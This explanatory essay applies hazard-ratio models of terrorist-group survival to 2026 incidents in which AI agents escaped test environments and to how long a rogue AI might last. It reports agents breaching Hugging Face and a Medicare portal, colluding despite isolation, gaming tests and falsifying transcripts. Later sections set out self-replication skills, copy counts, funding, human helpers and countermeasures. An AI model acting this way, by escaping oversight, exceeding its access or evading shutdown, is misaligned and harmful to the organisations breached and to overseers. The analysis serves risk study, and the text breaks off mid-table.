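| Competition with other groups | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Religious goals | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Activity across borders | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Price's study of leaders is the one that found no effect of size, and its choice of groups may be the reason. Price included few groups with fewer than four attacks, so most of the tiny groups that vanish right away are missing. The groups in his data that had ended lasted 13.9 years on average, compared with 7 years in the RAND list. Phillips notes that Price also used the logarithms of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for the four size classes, while other studies scored them from 0 to 3, but this can't explain the result because both scales have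 equal steps.

The perfect record of allies rests on only three studies, and Phillips carried out two of them on groups from the same years.

Results for competition are mixed partly because some studies count the groups in a country and others count violent rivalries. Phillips included both measures in one model in his 2012 dissertation. Each additional group in the country raised a group's hazard of ending by 3 percent, while having a violent rival lowered it by 42 percent. This supports the view that the number of groups and violent rivalry have opposite effects on survival, although the model does not distinguish among rivals.

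Religious groups tend to outlast left-wing ones, but a Harvard Belfer Center summary of Price's study describes them as more likely to end than nationalist groups. Cross-border activity is an even looser category than religion because it includes both having bases abroad and attacking abroad, which may affect survival differently.

Size and allies are therefore the best candidates for an adjustment. A count of significant results doesn't show how large the adjustment should be, so an analyst needs the estimates from a single model.

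### A worked estimate

Phillips's dissertation includes a proportional-hazards model that covers size, motive, allies and rivals together. It uses 622 groups active between 1987 and 2005, of which 376 ended in that period. The main hazard ratios are these:

| Trait | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Each step up in size class | 0.68 |
| Each additional ally | 0.61 |
| A violent rival | 0.58 |
| An ethnic motive | 0.65 |
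| A religious motive | 0.82 (not significant) |

The size classes are the four that RAND used. The model has no separate ratio for purely left-wing groups because it compares ethnic and religious groups with all the rest.

The formula S₀(t)^HR also needs a baseline survival curve, S₀(t), which is an assumption in this example. In Phillips's later list of 633 groups from the same years, 72 percent outlasted their first year and 30 percent reached their tenth. If about 9 percent of the remaining groups ended each year in between, 49 percent would be left at year five.

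In the example, this serves as the curve for a benchmark group with 100 to 999 members, one ally, no violent rival, and neither an ethnic nor a religious motive. Its size and number of allies are roughly typical, since groups with at least 100 members account for 62 percent of the yearly observations and the average number of allies is 1.5.

The first of two invented groups is left-wing, with fewer than 100 members and no allies. It is one size class and one ally below the benchmark, so its hazard ratio is 1/0.68 × 1/0.61, or about 2.42 before rounding. The second is religious, with 1,000 to 9,999 members and three allies. It is one size class and two allies above the benchmark, so its hazard ratio is 0.68 × 0.61², or about 0.25.

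| | Small left-wing group | Benchmark | Large religious group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio | 2.42 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Outlasts year one | 45% | 72% | 92% |
| Reaches year five | 18% | 49% | 84% |
| Reaches year ten | 5% | 30% | 74% |

The second group's ratio leaves out its religious motive because the estimated effect of religion isn't statistically significant. Including it would raise the group's estimated chance of surviving ten years only from 74 to 78 percent. In a version of the model without relationships between groups, the ratio for religion was 0.68 and weakly significant, so some of the apparent durability of religious groups may come from their allies.

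### How uncertain the estimate is

The published standard errors give a range of about 3 to 10 percent for the small group's chance of reaching its tenth year, and 66 to 80 percent for the large group's. These ranges assume that the errors in the two ratios are unrelated and that the baseline is exactly right.

The baseline is probably less certain than the ratios. In Gaibulloev and Sandler's data, 48 percent of groups reach a tenth year. Using that figure as the baseline would raise the small group's chance to 17 percent and the large group's to 83 percent.

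The ratios may also overstate the effects of size and allies, since durable groups have more time to grow and are more attractive partners. A cautious analyst could take the square root of each combined ratio, which gives 1.56 and 0.5. The chances of surviving ten years would then be 15 and 55 percent. Using the square root is a judgment, not an estimate, but it shows how much the forecast depends on treating the ratios as causal effects.

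A group's age also matters. Phillips checked the assumption that each ratio stays the same throughout a group's life, and the data seemed to support it. But when he estimated the model separately for groups at least five years old, size was no longer significantly linked to survival, and each ally lowered the hazard by 31 percent instead of 39.

This changes the forecast for a small group that has survived longer than expected. If the left-wing group reaches its fifth year, the original ratios give it a 30 percent chance of reaching its tenth (0.05 / 0.18, calculated before rounding). Using the estimates for older groups and dropping the adjustment for size raises that to 49 percent. An analyst should therefore redo the estimate as a group ages.

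### Why ratios from different studies don't combine

Taking the best estimate for each trait from a different study and multiplying them would usually give a wrong result, even if every estimate were right.

A hazard ratio adjusts only for the other traits in its model. In Phillips's model without relationships between groups, each step up in size class had a ratio of 0.53. When he added relationships and the number of groups in the country, the ratio was 0.68. Large groups tend to have more allies, so the first figure includes part of the benefit of allies. Multiplying it by a separate ratio for allies counts that part twice. Over three steps up in size, the error is large, since 0.53³ is 0.15 and 0.68³ is 0.31.

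Studies also define "ally" differently. Phillips counted groups as allies only if they had planned or carried out attacks together. Kahn also counted partners that shared money, weapons or training, and found a much weaker ratio of about 0.83 per ally in most of her data. If a group has five partners by Kahn's definition and two of them join its attacks, Phillips's ratio applies only to those two and gives 0.37. Applying it to all five would incorrectly give 0.08.

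The comparison group varies as well. Price compared each ideology with nationalist groups, while Blomberg and colleagues, in their 2011 study, compared each one with religious groups. Readers therefore can't directly compare a ratio for left-wing groups from one study with a ratio for religious groups from the other.

Some published estimates compare lifespans rather than hazards. The 2011 study also estimated directly how long groups last, and its model with the most control variables implies that a left-wing group lasts about 60 percent as long as a comparable religious one. An analyst who entered 0.6 as a hazard ratio would reverse this finding and wrongly predict that left-wing groups last longer.

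### The Symbionese Liberation Army

Three real groups give a rough check on the method. The Symbionese Liberation Army (SLA) was a left-wing group in California with about a dozen core members. It murdered the head of Oakland's schools in November 1973 and kidnapped the newspaper heiress Patricia Hearst three months later. Its leader and five other members died in a battle with the Los Angeles police in May 1974. Arrests in September 1975 ended the group.

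The SLA had the same traits as the hypothetical small group, so its estimated chance of ending within two years is 65 percent. It lasted about two years, but the predictors don't explain why it ended. Its kidnapping of a famous victim set off a national manhunt, and the model doesn't include how much attention a group attracts. After the group lost its leader, the survivors kept going for another 16 months.

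### 17 November

The Greek group 17 November was also left-wing, tiny and without close allies. It killed the CIA's station chief in Athens in December 1975 and later killed 22 other people. Police first arrested a member in June 2002, after a bomb exploded in his hands. Within weeks they had captured most of the other members.

If the yearly hazard in the small-group estimate stays the same after year ten, a group like 17 November has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting 27 years. With the cautious ratio, the chance is about 1 percent. The model gives 17 November a higher hazard than the SLA because Greece had about one twenty-fourth of the population of the United States, which raises the hazard by a factor of 1.8 according to Phillips's estimate.

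One such survivor doesn't refute the method, because people remember 17 November for having lasted. If 200 small groups each have a 1 percent chance of lasting 27 years, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent, compared with 18 percent if each has a 0.1 percent chance. The case therefore fits the cautious ratio better. Blomberg and colleagues' list of the 37 longest-lived groups also supports that ratio, since four of them, including the Japanese Red Army, had fewer than 100 members.

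Small size may also either help or hurt a group's survival, because a small group has fewer people to replace those it loses but also fewer who can betray it. Price cites anthropological research suggesting that people form genuine relationships most easily in groups of fewer than 150, which builds trust and cohesion. A membership count doesn't show whether a small group keeps its secrets. For 17 November, it was a better guide to how the group would end than to how long it would last, because a single accident allowed the police to break up the whole group.

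### The Kurdistan Workers' Party

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) began its armed campaign against Turkey in 1984. It announced its dissolution in May 2025, after its imprisoned leader, Abdullah Öcalan, called on it to disband. Blomberg and colleagues list it as a nationalist group with at least 1,000 members, and Phillips names the Grey Wolves, a Turkish nationalist group, as its violent rival.

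The hazard ratios for size, an ethnic motive and a rival multiply to 0.26 (0.68 × 0.65 × 0.58). By this estimate, the PKK with one ally would have had a 73 percent chance of reaching its tenth year and about a one in three chance of lasting 41 years, so its long life was not surprising.

However, the estimate may be right for the wrong reasons. When Phillips looked only at groups with at least 100 members, having allies was still significantly linked to survival, but size, an ethnic motive and having a violent rival were not. The PKK and 17 November were also active in the years he studied, so they test his model less well than a group from another period would.

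Whether a forecast about a group proves accurate can depend on whether it predicts the group's end or only less violence. *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting* (Freeman, 2014) lists the PKK, whose leader Öcalan was captured in 1999, among the cases that supporters of removing leaders cite because the loss of a leader either ended the group or reduced its violence. The PKK suspended its campaign after the capture but resumed it in 2004. A forecast of less violence would therefore have been right for several years, while a forecast that the group would soon end would have been wrong by about 25 years.

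The model gave no reason to expect the group to end in 2025 in particular. That date is also provisional, because groups sometimes announce that they are giving up violence and then return to it. The IRA made such declarations in 1994, 1998 and 2005, and Phillips dates its end to the last one.

Despite its long life, the PKK also didn't win the independent Kurdish state it first fought for. Phillips treats survival as one measure of a group's effectiveness, partly because the 27 groups in the RAND data that ended in victory had lasted 12 years on average, compared with 7 for the others. But few groups win, so even a confident forecast of survival is weak evidence that a group will succeed.

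### Common errors

The first error is to use a group's peak size before the group has reached it. Data on past groups include their largest membership, but a new group with 60 members has no such figure. If it later grows to 3,000, its ratio based on size alone falls from 1.47 to 0.68, and it can only grow that much if it survives. This error shows up when a method works much better on groups that have ended than on new ones. Blomberg and colleagues avoided it for tactics by using values from the start of each group's life, but their only measure of strength was peak size. A forecast should use the group's current size and be updated as the group changes.

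Another error is to learn only from famous survivors. The 37 longest-lived groups in the 2011 study scored 0.16 on average for varied attacks, twice the average for the full sample, because old groups have had more time to try different methods. In the model based on conditions at the start, varied attacks had no significant link to survival. An analyst has probably made this mistake if the evidence for a trait is a list of groups that had it and lasted, with no count of those that had it and failed. Suttmoeller and colleagues pointed out that no earlier study had concentrated on why short-lived groups end.

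A group that changes its name can be mistaken for one that has ended. The PKK called itself KADEK from 2002 and Kongra-Gel from 2003, then returned to its old name in 2005. In a dataset, this mistake appears as one group ending just as another starts in the same country with the same leaders and aims. A quiet period can also be mistaken for the end of a group. Price, for example, counted a group as ended after two years without a violent attack.

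A name change can also coincide with the end of a group's terrorism. Aum Shinrikyo, which lost more than 90 percent of its members during the 1990s, became Aleph after its leader was arrested. The organization survived but stopped using terrorism. When a group changes its name, the analyst has to check what its members did afterward.

### Explaining survival and forecasting it

The most common error may be to read a statistically significant predictor as an accurate forecast. In Phillips's model, the estimate for group size is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. This shows that larger groups last longer on average, but not how often a larger group outlasts a smaller one.

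Under proportional hazards, this can be calculated. If one group has a hazard ratio of HR compared with another, the chance that it lasts longer is

1 / (1 + HR)

With a hazard ratio of 0.68, a group one size class larger outlasts the smaller one 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The forecast is much more accurate when several traits favor the same group. The large religious group has about a tenth of the hazard of the small left-wing group, so it would last longer about 91 percent of the time. For the SLA and 17 November, population was the only difference used in the estimate, and the resulting prediction of which group would last longer was wrong.

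Researchers who want to explain survival can learn a lot from a small effect, because it may show what keeps groups alive, but a forecaster needs to know how large the errors are for groups that weren't used to fit the model. Phillips compared his models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra variables. Adding variables for the groups' traits and relationships improved the score, but he calculated it on the same groups he used to fit the models.

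A proper test of forecasting would estimate the ratios from groups founded before, say, 1998, then predict the survival of groups founded later, using only what observers could have known in each group's first year. Among groups given a 70 percent chance of reaching year five, about 70 percent should do so. The forecasts should also be more accurate than the base rate alone. If they aren't, an analyst would do better to use the base rate for every new group, even if studies have found many significant predictors.

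## How long unauthorized AI activity has lasted so far

The groups in these studies all consisted of people, and the evidence about AI systems is much newer. In 2026, AI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of several outside organizations. The best-documented cases happened while developers were training or testing the agents.

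These agents fit only half the definition of a rogue AI, because they acted outside their developers' authority but the developers could still switch them off. The important dates in each case are when the unauthorized activity began, when someone noticed it, and when it stopped.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the public internet from the closed test environment at 00:06 UTC on July 8. Many had exercises that turned out to have no solution, and they began looking for ways to cheat.

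OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warns that these agents are often unreliable.

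*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own timeline, which covers about 4.5 days, from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. The agents had not yet reached Hugging Face's systems when the timeline begins. They first extracted data from its production systems at 04:38 on July 11, and they spent 2.4 days inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind them. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents' last action came after the security team had cut network access. The attack was already winding down, because many of the agents' runs had ended early on July 12. METR doesn't know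 why they ended.

OpenAI took much longer to notice. At 12:03 on July 19, a monitoring tool raised the alert that led to the shutdown. The agents had reached the internet 11.5 days earlier. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the shutdown, agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. One of them solved its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

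OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until July 20. On July 17, it had contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them.

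By July 23 OpenAI believed it had shut down every model in the family mainly responsible, but it later found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. Finding them all on its own computers took OpenAI ten days from the first alert.

### Warnings before the attack

Agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI server on May 12. On May 26 they reached the internet and used other people's Hugging Face accounts to run small relay programs. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity led to the July breach.

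Agents gained administrator control of the internal server on June 26, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to a test but decided they didn't need to stop it. The agents then used the server so heavily that it failed, and OpenAI took it offline on July 5, eight days after the alert. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

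The warnings also make it uncertain how long the episode lasted, just as a lull in attacks makes it uncertain how long a terrorist group lasted. The episode lasted 2.4 days counting only the time inside Hugging Face, 11.7 days counting from internet access to the first shutdowns, and 68 days counting from the first message in May to July 19. The May and July agents were different runs, but the main model behind the July attack had trained while the first message board was open. On July 19, agents using another model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

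The joint effort also outlasted individual agents. About ten hours after one agent set up the main message board in July, a new agent began to take over much of the coordination. This resembles a terrorist group surviving a change of leader, except that every recruit came from OpenAI, which launched more agents on July 10 and 11. If OpenAI had stopped launching agents, the collective could not have replaced its members.

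### The Medicare portal

On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from emails and text messages released by the government. After failing to get unpublished data from another agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. and retrieved both public and nonpublic data.

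OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days after the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on September 15, 88 days after the breach.

The 88 days measure how long the flaw stayed open, not how long the agent was active. OpenAI found no evidence of continuing access, so the intrusion probably ended that morning without anyone intervening. OpenAI also found no sign that the agent had read patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official inquiry will examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

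### The breaches during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began checking its own records on July 23 because of the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into outside systems. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

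In the six runs, the models broke into the systems of three organizations, and each incident ended differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data from a company in four separate runs. In each run it recognized that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry for the programming language Python. PyPI's automated security removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. The model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
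- An unreleased research model broke into a company's online application, concluded from the evidence that the target was real, and stopped on its own.

Anthropic found all three incidents on July 24. The earliest dates from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents under different conditions don't show a trend.

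### The intervals compared

| Case | Time until someone noticed | Time until the activity stopped | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on the internet, from July 8 | 11.5 days (OpenAI) | 11.7 days to the first shutdowns | OpenAI ended the test runs |
| The same attack inside Hugging Face, from July 11 | At most 2.4 days (Hugging Face) | 2.4 days | Hugging Face cut access, after many runs had ended |
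| Medicare portal, June 19 | At most 54 days (OpenAI), 84 days (Services Australia) | Probably the same morning | No one intervened |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Found July 24 (Anthropic) | By the end of each run | No one intervened |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Found July 24 (Anthropic) | About an hour for the package | PyPI's automated security removed it |
| Anthropic research model | Found July 24 (Anthropic) | Before the run ended | The model stopped itself |

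The activity in the Medicare and Anthropic cases was probably short, although it took weeks or months to discover. Treating the discovery date as the end of the activity would greatly overstate how long these agents operated.

The discovery times also depend on when someone decided to look. Anthropic found its incidents in a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) says the Medicare case was discovered for the same reason. If a review on July 24 had found two equally visible breaches, one from April 24 and one from July 17, their delays would have been 91 and 7 days. Without the Hugging Face attack, the delays might have been much longer.

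Victims seem more likely to notice agents that are very active. Hugging Face noticed its attack and recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attackers. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains a set of mathematics problems for testing AI, on October 20. Trajectory Labs, a research company, had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it logged 36,411 requests to a test address and 487 messages. Trajectory Labs later moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents found their way back to the real one.

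### Cases outside the public record

Many incidents remain unpublished. California, which sued OpenAI on November 16, says the company lost control of its AI agents at least 80 times (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). Most of these incidents had not been public, according to Inc. Russia (2026), which also reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety.

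Other counts differ widely. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. METR had documented only 44 cases, but according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these include agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions. Nobody yet knows what share of all break-ins the published cases represent.

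The published cases may not be typical, either. Short lists of terrorist groups tend to miss those that attacked once and disappeared, and the AI cases probably have a similar bias. An attack that lasts for days and hits a well-known company is more likely to lead to a technical report than a one-minute break-in, which may leave only a few lines in a log.

### Whose computers the agents ran on

None of the main cases involved a model that ran on computers it had obtained for itself. In the July attack, agents ran programs on outside machines and stored files in other people's accounts, but the models directing those programs still ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's list of key events includes no theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a copy would need to run elsewhere. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in any of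 its three incidents.

The total lifespan of an agent that depends on its developer is roughly

lifespan = time until the developer notices + time until it shuts the agent down

unless the task ends first. In the July attack, the first part was 11.5 days and the second began to take effect after five and a half hours. For a system running elsewhere, detection would only start the search for it. The second part could be much longer, and these cases provide no measurement of it.

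An analyst also cannot treat the July agents as censored cases in a survival curve. A censored terrorist group still faces arrests and defections when the data stop. The agents never had to pay for computers or find new ones after losing access, so the length of their activity is almost no evidence of how often an independent system would fail at either. The closest evidence is that they lost access to Hugging Face after 2.4 days, which shows that a determined victim can quickly shut agents out of its own machines.

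A developer can also lose some of its power to stop an agent. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. The article also describes a United Nations panel's stricter standard for loss of control, under which people must be unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. OpenAI stopped the runs on the day of the alert, though it had to rebuild the affected cluster. If it had reacted as slowly as in June, the agents would have kept that access for another week.

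The agents' aims also limit the comparison. They were trying to pass a test. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, while Hugging Face believed they did it to get the answers. Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude pursued a goal of its own in any of its incidents. A system trying to survive might have stayed quieter and tried to copy itself before anyone noticed.

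The lack of independent cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI and Anthropic found many of the known incidents by searching records of their own training and test runs. A copy running elsewhere would not appear in those records, except perhaps at the moment it escaped. Agents may also falsify the records. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer.

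### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have tested some of the skills a model would need to survive on its own. In the April 2025 paper RepliBench, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute divided self-replication into four parts. A model must obtain resources such as money and computing power, get hold of its own weights, set up a copy on new computers, and keep that copy running for a long time.

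The team built 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five models. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 families, but on only 9 when limited to the hardest version of each. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving quickly.

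The team gave a model ten attempts and counted a success if at least one worked, so a model could score above 50 percent even if most of its attempts failed. If each attempt has a 7 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is 52 percent (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Outside a test, a failed attempt might alert the police or a cloud provider.

In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its tests of these component skills had risen from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. It still judged that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating themselves in the real world. Completing every step in sequence is harder than doing well on separate skills. If a model has a 60 percent chance of completing each of four independent steps, it completes all four only 13 percent of the time. Retries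 would raise that figure, but a single step that the model can't do would reduce it to zero.

Both evaluations predate the models in the 2026 incidents, so the institute's judgment may no longer hold. The incidents provide newer but less systematic evidence. OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts and machines for days, which demonstrates part of the first skill. Mythos 5 had more trouble with money. It needed an email account to publish its package, and it sought a phone number to open one. It tried several ways to get money for the number and failed, then found a free email provider that didn't require one. A model that can't raise a small sum, even dishonestly, would struggle to pay for computers every month, although it might steal computing power instead.

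Keeping a copy running matters most for lifespan, because the copy has to succeed repeatedly. A system that had to find new computers every month, with a 90 percent chance of success each time, would have only a 28 percent chance of lasting a year (0.9¹²), even though it would look highly capable in any single test. A better evaluation would place copies in a closed network, have defenders hunt them for weeks, and record when each one fails. This would give a survival curve that researchers could compare directly with those for terrorist groups.

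## Whether a rogue AI would be short-lived or durable

No published case shows an AI system surviving on computers it obtained for itself, so researchers have no lifespan data for a survival curve. They can still ask whether the traits that lengthen or shorten a terrorist group's life would have the same effect on a rogue AI's.

### Copies, models and successors

Whether a rogue AI would be short-lived or durable depends on what an analyst counts, because one model can run on many computers at once. A single running copy is comparable to a terrorist cell, all the unauthorized copies of one model to a terrorist group, and a succession of different rogue systems to a wave of terrorism.

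Suppose defenders find and delete a fifth of all copies each week. A single copy then has an 11 percent chance of lasting ten weeks. If 20 copies run independently, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one lasts that long, even if none makes more copies. If a new rogue system escapes every two months, there may always be at least one at large over a period of years, even though each disappears within three months.

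The most useful unit to compare with a terrorist group is the set of all unauthorized copies of one model. Its lifespan runs from the first copy to the end of the last one, but the end is hard to date if a copy is stored and nobody is running it. A rogue AI could also restart after a pause long enough to end a terrorist group, because a group usually loses members during a long pause, while stored model weights remain intact.

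In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes full escape, which remains hypothetical, from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, which have both happened. Only a fully escaped AI would have to survive on its own, as a terrorist group does.

### Computing power instead of recruits

In Clauset and Gleditsch's growth model, a terrorist group must add members to attack more often. A rogue AI could do more by running more copies of itself, which need no recruiting or training, so its growth would be limited largely by hardware and money instead of labor.

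If one copy of a large model needs eight AI chips that rent for $2.50 an hour each, it costs about $14,400 a month to run, and 100 copies cost $1.44 million a month. A rogue system would have to earn that money, steal it, or steal the computing power. Clauset and Gleditsch expected labor to limit small groups the most. Hardware would presumably limit a newly escaped system the most, because it would have no savings and few machines.

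News coverage of an attack can help a terrorist group recruit, but coverage of an attack by a rogue AI would mainly lead people to try to track it down. A rogue AI would grow through quiet theft or ordinary paid work, so an analyst could infer little about its size from a long period without visible attacks.

A simple model of births and deaths shows how much the number of copies matters. Let each copy disappear at a rate d and make new copies at a rate b. If b is greater than d, a population that starts with n copies has this chance of eventually dying out:

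(d / b)ⁿ

If a rogue AI's copies are lost at least as fast as new ones are made, the population is certain to die out. If 20 of every 100 copies disappear each week and every 100 copies make 25 new ones, a system with one copy has an 80 percent chance of dying out, while a system with 20 copies has about a 1 percent chance. Most escapes would then fail early, but the few that survived the first weeks would be very hard to end. Similarly, many terrorist groups are short-lived and a few last a long time.

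The formula assumes that copies disappear independently and ignores the risk that one copy exposes the rest. If each copy has a 1 percent chance per week of leading investigators to the whole network, 100 copies have a 63 percent chance each week. A rogue AI with a few well-hidden copies might outlast one with thousands, as the tiny Greek group 17 November outlasted many larger groups. The effect of size on how long terrorist groups survive therefore applies only partly to rogue AIs.

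### Whether there is anything to bargain over

In the RAND data, 141 of the 404 terrorist groups that ended, counting those that splintered, did so by settling with a government or by winning. If a rogue AI could do neither and every other risk stayed the same, its risk of ending at any given time would be about a third lower than a terrorist group's.

A settlement is possible only if a government can offer something that serves the AI's goals. The agents in the 2026 incidents were mostly trying to complete a task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that took egregious actions to gain long-term power. A system with such a narrow aim might be short-lived even if no one stopped it, because it might stop by itself once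 it had finished, like a terrorist group that disbands after its one planned attack.

An AI whose goal is to keep running is harder to satisfy. A government could offer it limited computing power in return for good behavior, but neither side could easily trust the other. The government couldn't check that every hidden copy had stopped, and the AI would have little protection against deletion after it revealed where its copies were. Human groups face a similar problem when they disarm, but their members can usually go home, and outside mediators can count the weapons.

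Governments may not know what a rogue AI wants. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which a simulated committee of senior US officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The agents were spreading without known motives, which leaves a government with nobody to negotiate with and no demand to meet.

### Human helpers, states and other AIs

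People could pass identity checks for a rogue AI, then rent servers and open bank accounts for it. Identity checks are the hardest obstacle for current models, which had trouble with them in tests of self-replication, but a person can pass one in minutes. Some people might help for money, others because they believed the AI deserved to survive, and some might not know who was employing them. The police could arrest and question any of these helpers, so a rogue AI with human allies would be vulnerable to informers, as terrorist groups are.

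A government might shelter a rogue AI to use it against an enemy. It could offer data centers, electricity and protection from foreign police, which would solve most of the AI's material problems. But Carter found that a safe haven can also endanger a group, and a host that owned the building and the power supply would have even more control over the AI than a sponsor has over a terrorist group. The host would also have reason to fear that the AI might attack the host's own networks.

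Other AI systems are the least predictable allies. OpenAI's agents worked together in July even though the company had meant to isolate them, so agents can cooperate without much preparation. But agents built on the same model are more like members of one group than separate allies. A different model might just as easily report the rogue system to its own developer.

Kahn's hazard ratio of 0.83 per ally can't be assumed to apply to a rogue AI. It comes from data on groups that shared money, weapons and fighters. A rogue AI may also get more help from one person who can pass identity checks than from five other AI systems that can't.

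### What the authorities could do

A developer can end a rogue AI fairly easily while it still runs on the developer's computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

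The agents were notably weak at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting an adversary's actions, all skills that a hunted organization needs. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its finding is already a poor guide to the newest models. The companies could also redact their own information or withdraw without public notice, although METR stands by its conclusions.

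The July attack fits this assessment reasonably well, since OpenAI was slow to notice its agents but began stopping them within hours once it did.

If a rogue AI were running outside its developer's computers, the authorities would have to cut off what it needs to operate. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five dependencies: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electricity. An AI would need all five to operate on a global scale, though it could keep running locally with only some of them. Gruetzemacher proposes measures that escalate from isolating particular systems, or at most a single facility, to shutting down parts of the cloud and the network, and finally to shutting off power and production. These last measures could cut billions of people off from medicine, food and water.

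Investigators could also trace a rogue AI's payments. A system that rents computers has to pay every month, and each payment gives a bank or cloud provider another chance to notice something odd and freeze the account. A system that steals computing power avoids those bills, but it causes unusual network traffic and slows down the machines it uses. Governments that tracked the location of advanced chips could narrow the search further.

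A rogue AI would be much harder to stop once it had spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that the United States might take alone at short notice. They are meant for a scenario in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers, coordinates the copies over the internet and threatens humanity.

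- **Nuclear explosions in space** would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike.
- **Shutting down the internet** would slow the AI's spread. Nine of the 12 organizations that run the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, have their headquarters in the United States. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly, and copies already running would survive.
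- **Other AI programs** could compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt and delete its copies. Vermeer considers these somewhat more promising than the other two, but they don't exist yet and might themselves escape control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably offer no reliable way to stop a rogue AI. He didn't consider local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, or attempts to deter or persuade the AI, so his study doesn't show that smaller outbreaks would be unstoppable.

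METR and Vermeer reach such different conclusions because they consider different stages of a rogue AI's life. Gruetzemacher's four types of hostile system make this clearer:

| | Not yet widely established | Deeply established |
|---|---|---|
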